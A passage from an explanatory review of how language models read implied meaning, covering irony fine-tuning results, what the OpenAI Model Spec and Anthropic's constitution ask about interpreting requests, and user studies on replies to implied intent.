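All six scores rose, by 3.4 points on average, compared with 30 points on the drama. The two tests of implied meaning have 300 questions each, so a gain of 0.5 or 1.5 points is only a few questions and could be chance. The sarcasm tests improved more, as one would expect if the model had learned to suspect that people mean the opposite of what they say. But suspicion alone can't explain its 4-point gain at choosing between two texts.

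The method worked when Kang and colleagues trained fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on other collections. The macro-F1 for classifying types of irony rose from 19.1 to 47.3 on English tweets and from 17.8 to 40.5 on a Chinese irony collection. A small model can evidently learn to read a particular kind of remark from a few hundred good examples, but it has to learn each kind separately.

### What developers ask of their models

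Chatbot developers also have to decide how far a model should go beyond the words of a request. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asked them to consider both the letter and the spirit of instructions. A user who pastes only an error message probably wants an explanation. Someone who asks whether the tooth fairy is real may be a parent with a child listening, so the recommended answer doesn't reveal the truth.

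The same document limits how much a model may infer. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest ways to approach the colleague but must never message them on its own initiative. When the user's intention is unclear, the model should make a safe guess, state its assumptions or ask. It should assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want. OpenAI adds that agents, which act on a user's behalf, should keep the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding low. This is close to the rule from the section on ambiguity that a question is worth asking when $pL > c$.

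OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it writes that models must understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions. Faithfulness to human intent is now the first of five core values. A new subsection explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI concedes that its current models don't fully meet the document's standards and is exploring new training methods, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

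The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so a model can't learn from them what to do in hard cases. Hints are mostly hard cases, because although almost anyone can see that a pasted error message is a request for help, "I have no microwave" might be a complaint, a correction or just a fact.

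In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A person who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one is too literal, a form of under-reading. A person who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new arguments, so rewriting the content is too liberal, a form of over-reading.

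Both companies had told software developers in 2025 that their newer models take instructions more literally. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-4.1 warned that earlier models had guessed more freely at what a prompt was meant to achieve. Anthropic's guide for Claude 4 advised customers who missed the extra initiative of older models to ask for it explicitly. A model can follow a stated limit exactly and still infer the purpose of a request where the wording leaves it open. But literal reading helps developers who write long, precise prompts, not people who type one vague line into a chat window. Training that rewards literal reading could weaken a model's ability to infer intent, or the reverse, though none of the tests described here measures that trade-off.

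### Do users prefer replies to what they implied?

Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, tested this with 30 short messages that they wrote themselves. Ten implied a question, ten implied a request for guidance ("My laptop is slow and keeps crashing"), and ten mainly expressed a feeling ("I feel so relieved today"). Five models, the strongest being GPT-4o, answered each message with and without a note in the prompt that described the kind of message and what its writer wanted. With the note, the models didn't have to infer these things, so the study measures how a correct reading affects the reply.

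Eighty-four people each rated 20 replies on five-point scales without seeing the two versions side by side. The table shows how much higher they rated replies written with the note.

| Type of message | Gain in relevance | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Implied question | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Implied request for guidance | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Expression of feeling | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The gains averaged about a quarter of a point and were reliable overall, but the differences between the three types could be chance. It is plausible that implied questions gained least in quality, because a model that takes "I keep hearing about this and I don't get it" literally will probably explain the thing anyway. A model that takes "I feel so relieved today" literally is more likely to lecture on relief.

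In a second experiment, 29 other people saw both versions together and chose the one written with the note in 196 of 290 cases, or 67.6%. This overstates the general preference, because Hota and Jokinen drew the ten pairs from those where ratings had differed by more than 2 points. They say the result applies only to such pairs. Their significance test also treats the 290 choices as independent, though the choices concern only ten pairs. If the share preferring that version varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error would be about 18 points, and the result could not be distinguished from an even split.

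The study also didn't compare its note with one of similar length that doesn't mention what the user wants. When Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke gave models irrelevant sentences in place of Grice's maxims, most of the improvement remained, so some of this study's gain may come from giving the model more guidance of any kind.
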